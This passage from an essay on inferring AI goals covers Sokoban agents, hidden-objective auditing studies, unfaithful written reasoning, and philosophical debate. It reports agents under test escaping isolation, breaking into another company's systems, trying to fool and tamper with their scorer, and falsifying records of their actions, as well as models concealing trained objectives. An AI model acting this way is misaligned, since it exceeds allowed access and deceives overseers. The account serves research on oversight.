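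The same caution applies to attributing goals to the agent. In the levels with corridors, it passes up an immediate point so that it can fill the other target later. This suggests that its goal is to fill all the targets. But the network may only be detecting a conflict between two parts of its map, since the agent cannot both leave a box at the entrance and walk through. Bush and colleagues suspect that the second layer, or the step from the second to the third, does something like this. A network could resolve many such conflicts without representing the state in which all four targets are full.

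There is strong evidence that the agent plans routes from boxes to targets and acts on those plans. On the structural view, it would also be reasonable to say that the agent has a goal, as long as that goal is only to get boxes to targets by whatever route the network can find.

### Whether the goal survives new surroundings

Bush and colleagues tested the agent on levels unlike those it was trained on. It formed suitable plans in levels with five or six boxes and targets. When a new wall blocked a planned route, it found another. When removing a wall opened a better route, it switched in some levels but kept to the old route in others, perhaps because it treats a complete route as settled. These are chosen examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

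The strangest of these levels had no agent on the board. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although nothing could push the boxes, and in some cases the routes later disappeared for unexplained reasons. So the tendency to connect boxes with targets persists under a drastic change to the level. But the network also does this when no plan could succeed, which is evidence against the claim that it makes plans because it predicts they will bring about a result.

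The agent can fail on much larger boards because activations fade along a long route. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the relevant weights by 20%, the network solved a zigzag puzzle at sizes up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before. Its failures on those boards therefore look like a loss of skill rather than a change of goal.

None of these changes separates the targets from what training rewarded, the way moving the coin did in CoinRun. But the Sokoban agent's targets were in different places from level to level, so training ruled out a goal such as "push boxes to the right-hand side". The remaining explanations are more alike. One is that the agent tries to fill as many targets as possible, and another is that it connects boxes to targets and follows the first route it completes. A researcher could distinguish them with a level in which filling the nearest target makes two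 others impossible to fill. Given enough time to plan, an agent with the first goal should leave the nearest target empty.

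## Language models with hidden or disputed objectives

A Sokoban agent can only move around a small board, so researchers can list most of the goals it might have. The list is much longer for language models, which can write about almost anything, and for agents built from them, which can also run programs and use other computers. To test whether people can still identify a model's goal, researchers have deliberately given models goals and asked others to find them.

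### A model trained to hide its objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported the first large test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The test built on a common way of training chatbots, in which a second network, the *reward model*, scores the chatbot's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models can give high scores for odd reasons, and a chatbot can learn to exploit this. The hidden objective in the test was to do whatever reward models would score highly, even if the user would not want it.

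Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases in its answers and not to reveal its objective when asked.

Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit only some of the reward model biases it had read about, but it exploited the others too. Habits learned one at a time, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not extend to these new cases, whereas a model that tries to please reward models would use anything it had read about them. This is better evidence for the objective than the researchers' intention to instil it, because training can produce a different goal from the intended one, as it did in CoinRun. It still doesn't settle finer distinctions, such as whether the model aims at a high rating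 or writes as it thinks a highly rated assistant would.

Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

The successful teams drew on conversations, training documents and the model's internal features. To find features, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations so that only a few of its many units are active at once. The training data helped greatly because it included documents describing the biases, which a team could find if it knew roughly what to search for. These documents are evidence of what the model was taught, but a team still needed the model's behaviour or features to show that the model had used them. With only four teams, we can't tell whether the fourth failed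 because it lacked the weights, because it lacked the training data, or by chance.

Conversation alone could have been enough to uncover the model's hidden objective. In a follow-up study, researchers who already knew the objective compared eight techniques for finding it. One was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had learned not to reveal the objective when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed it when writing as the user.

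Later audits used language models as auditors. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), from Anthropic, reports that an automated auditor identified this model's objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the figure to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. None of the models disclosed its hidden behaviour when asked directly. The automated auditor did best with tools that generated varied prompts for the model, while tools for examining the model's internals helped less. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not improve the auditor's results, so part of the difficulty is using the evidence. Models that learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that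 learned it from demonstrations.

The success rates of these audits depend heavily on how researchers trained the objective into the model. They also depend on the model having an objective to find. A team that audits an ordinary model has nobody to tell it whether its answer is right, and the model may have several goals, or none that anyone could state in a sentence.

### Agents that broke into another company

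A case with no known correct answer arose in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

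The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Each had to obtain a secret piece of data from a program by exploiting one specified weakness, but many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand the *scorer*, the program that would decide whether they had passed, so that they could fool it. They also considered whether the agents wanted to steal solutions to their tasks, but ranked this motive lower.

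Part of their case is that the agents had little to gain from stealing answers. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible, which would have left no legitimate solution to steal. The agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they held the answers back and started large joint projects to make cheating look legitimate. The attack grew out of one of these projects.

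The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and they could have passed just by submitting their answers. The attack makes sense as an attempt to pass only if we also attribute this false belief to the agents. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, we have to infer a goal together with a way of choosing, and here the investigators also had to infer a belief.

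The investigators could do this because they had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their *written reasoning*, the text a model produces for itself before it acts or answers. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wrote that they hoped to find solutions to specific tasks, or to obtain passwords and computing resources that the group could share.

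One agent, which coordinated much of the cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. When the other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as we would expect if it cared about Hugging Face only as a means of passing the test. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of its computing budget.

### Rival motives and the investigators' confidence

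The agents presumably wanted to understand the scorer as a means to something else, but the investigation reveals less about what that was. The simplest explanation is that each agent wanted to pass its own test. However, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others useful information. This suggests some inclination to help the group, which Wijk and colleagues also found in the agents' reasoning. But the volunteers may have had little to lose, since the agents who recruited them looked for ones with little budget left, and some volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

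Many agents may also have been just doing what other agents asked. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator mentioned above. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to look into how the behaviour arose in training. Motives could also vary from agent to agent, and at least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

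Many agents wanted to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about doing so was always about the automated scorer rather than people at OpenAI. The investigators also searched for signs that agents wanted to deceive humans and found few. In one of the most serious cases, an agent gave a misleading description of a harmful change it was proposing to some software.

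Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary and say only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. They do not quantify their confidence, but they explain at length why it is limited. Most of the records were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It had also powered about 5% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. They had most of the relevant records, but many of these had small gaps, and about 7% contained actions that the agents had deliberately falsified, apparently only as small tests.

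A more serious limitation is that the investigators could not experiment on the model behind the other 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. It would have been useful to tell some agents that the scorer checked only their answers. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer in order to pass, they should have submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone. If they mainly wanted to help the group or gain access to more computers, they might have continued. Moving the coin in CoinRun was this kind of experiment, but the investigators had only the agents' behavior under the original conditions.

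### What written reasoning can show about a goal

The judgement about motive therefore depends a good deal on what the agents wrote. Models can misreport their reasons, just as Haiku, in the earlier example, described a method of adding that it had not used.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks where an improper shortcut earned a high score. The models learned to take the shortcut almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

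Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a subtler failure in the same year. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and then whether the second was larger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. At least one of the arguments could not have been the real reason for the answer, though neither argument would reveal this on its own.

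Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning expressed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it went on cheating but no longer wrote about it. So we can conclude little from the absence of a bad goal in a model's reasoning unless we know how the model was trained.

The Hugging Face agents' reasoning deserves more trust than these results might suggest, because it was incriminating. A system trying to give a good impression would be unlikely to write that it planned to fool the scorer. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made little apparent effort to falsify their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on the content of their reasoning.

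A hint can change a single answer without the model writing anything about it, but a project that lasts several days and involves hundreds of agents is much harder to carry out without writing down what to do next. The agents acted on their own notes and one another's messages, so at least some of this text helped cause what they did. This makes the text good evidence about their plans. It is weaker evidence about why they adopted those plans, because an agent that joined out of a trained habit of cooperating could still write that it joined to learn about the scorer.

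### Chalmers's proposal

If researchers could read an agent's beliefs and goals from its activations, they would not have to rely on what it wrote. Chalmers (2025) proposes a research programme for doing this in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or expecting that something is the case. For example, an agent might believe the proposition "The scorer checks our records", doubt it or want it to be true.

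Researchers often look for the concepts a model is using, but they can't identify its goals from concepts alone. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model could believe that a war has started or have starting a war as its goal. The maze experiments were ambiguous in the same way, since activating the cheese channels may have changed only where the mouse "believed" the cheese was.

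Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a system that would use facts about a network's computation, and where necessary its surroundings, to list the network's attitudes as they change. In his example of a chess program, the log would record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which others and the mechanism responsible for each.

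A log for one of the Hugging Face agents might begin with the goal of passing the test, followed by the beliefs that the scorer checks records and that Hugging Face holds information about it. Or it might begin with the goal of doing what the coordinator asked. Both logs could end in the same actions and even the same written reasoning, so METR's investigators could have used a reliable log to determine which goal the agent had, a question they had to leave open.

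Chalmers goes through the main methods available and finds that none can yet produce such a log:

- Experiments like those on the Eiffel Tower locate one fact at a time. They can also be fragile. After an edit that moves the tower to Rome, the model may say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but fail to complete "Rome has a tower called" with its name.
- Probes need training examples for which researchers already know the right answer. This is possible for the position of a piece on a board, but much harder for most of what a language model might believe.
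- Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody thought to look for, but mostly these correspond to concepts. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge does not tell us what the model thinks about the bridge.
- Written reasoning already consists of propositions, and sometimes states goals. But it may be inaccurate, it leaves a lot out, and it is of use only for models that actually reason in writing.

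The first three methods have made some progress with beliefs but almost none with goals. Researchers can train a probe on sentences labeled true or false, but nobody has similar labels for models' goals. Models with implanted objectives might provide some, since researchers know roughly what those models' goals are. A probe trained on them could still fail on a goal that arose by accident, and researchers would have no easy way to notice.

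Chalmers does not think mechanism can replace behaviour. He contrasts Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who both asked how to work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Davidson allowed only evidence about behaviour, while Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger. Chalmers follows Lewis in admitting internal facts, but he thinks behaviour helps determine what those facts amount to. Roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about were its beliefs true. Chalmers thinks this connection is probably part of what wanting is, so a state with no influence on what a system does could not be a desire, however closely it matched some outcome.

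More generally, he says, most theories of what an internal state represents appeal to the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. Researchers can test for the information with probes and for the use with interventions. This resembles the structural view of goals, but adds that we have to identify beliefs and goals together.

Chalmers uses notions broader than belief and desire, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target, in some sense. This avoids the objection that networks have no minds and therefore no beliefs or desires, but it makes the attribution weaker. A log entry such as "Goal: pass the test" would then help us explain and predict what an agent does, without implying that the agent minds failing.

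### Whether there are propositions to find

In a draft paper, *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, the philosopher Anna Tsvetkov doubts that such logs are possible with anything like present methods. One problem is that a probe may assemble a proposition that the network never does. Jiahai Feng and colleagues found that when a model reads that Bob lives in Peru and Alice lives in Laos, it marks "Bob" and "Peru" with one shared tag and "Alice" and "Laos" with another, and that a probe can use these tags to recover who lives where. Tsvetkov compares this to putting the same label on two files, which doesn't merge them into one. She thinks a network represents a proposition only if it combines the concepts into a single structure.

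This requirement seems too demanding. If swapping the tags made the model answer that Bob lives in Laos, and plan his journey accordingly, the tags would affect its behavior as we expect a belief about where Bob lives to, and it would not matter much whether the network stored that belief in one place. Tsvetkov is right, though, that a successful probe can't show that the model uses the tags this way, since the probe may combine the information itself, like the overly powerful mappings that Sutter and colleagues studied.

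The next problem she raises is harder to answer. Networks represent more features than they have units, so features overlap, and one pattern of activity may fit several attitudes at once. Researchers have found a direction in some models' activations that makes them refuse requests, and one could describe this direction as a desire not to help. Later studies found several such directions, with different effects on how and why the model refuses. If an attitude depends on many patterns, each of which also contributes to other attitudes, we can't translate patterns into attitudes one by one.

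A log of a system's attitudes also has to leave some out, because anyone who believes that a queen move will win is arguably committed to believing endless other claims, such as that either the move will win or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes or the most significant ones. Tsvetkov replies that inactive ones can matter, since a stereotype stored in the weights may affect a model's answers without ever becoming an active thought. She considers keeping only attitudes that make a causal difference, but points out that some have small effects that add up.

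An incomplete log is less of a problem when the question is specific. METR's investigators only needed to know which of a few goals explained the attack, and such a log could have helped if it were accurate about those goals. Tsvetkov's objection is stronger when someone uses a log to show that a model has *no* dangerous goal, because the log might have left one out.

### Behaviour before mechanism

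Friedman and Duede (2026) are more sceptical still. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they doubt that looking inside a language model could establish that it has beliefs and desires, though they don't claim that it lacks them. Researchers usually write down what a belief should do, search for an internal state that does it, and call that state a belief. Friedman and Duede object that the same state might also meet the criteria for something other than a belief.

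Their main example is *acceptance*. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and argue consistently on that basis, without believing it. Unlike someone who believes it, she drops the assumption when she goes home. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while what we accept depends on what is at stake. A probe trained to tell true sentences from false ones can't distinguish belief from acceptance. We have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes.

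Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it may settle on "hat" as the last word before it writes the line, but "cat" can still influence how the line develops. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the model isn't committed to "hat" the way a person is committed to an intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people with firm intentions also keep a second plan available and avoid actions that would rule it out. They think we can't decide between these readings by studying the internal state in isolation.

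Friedman and Duede recommend starting with a model's behaviour in many different circumstances, just as biologists had to study more than a single feather to discover flight. In one study they cite, models gave their opinions on moral and political questions and then chose between actions, such as using disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had read about or debated the topic, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede argue that such results help us decide when to trust a model, whether or not we call its opinions beliefs.

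They are right that researchers need varied behaviour to interpret internal evidence, and Chalmers could agree. But behaviour can also mislead. The model in Marks and colleagues' study had learned to conceal its objective in ordinary conversation, and Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Researchers can never try every situation, and a suspicious internal feature can help them choose which ones to try. To find out whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it, a researcher could raise the stakes and check both whether the model still acts on the claim and whether the internal state that seemed to represent it is still there and still affects the model's behaviour.
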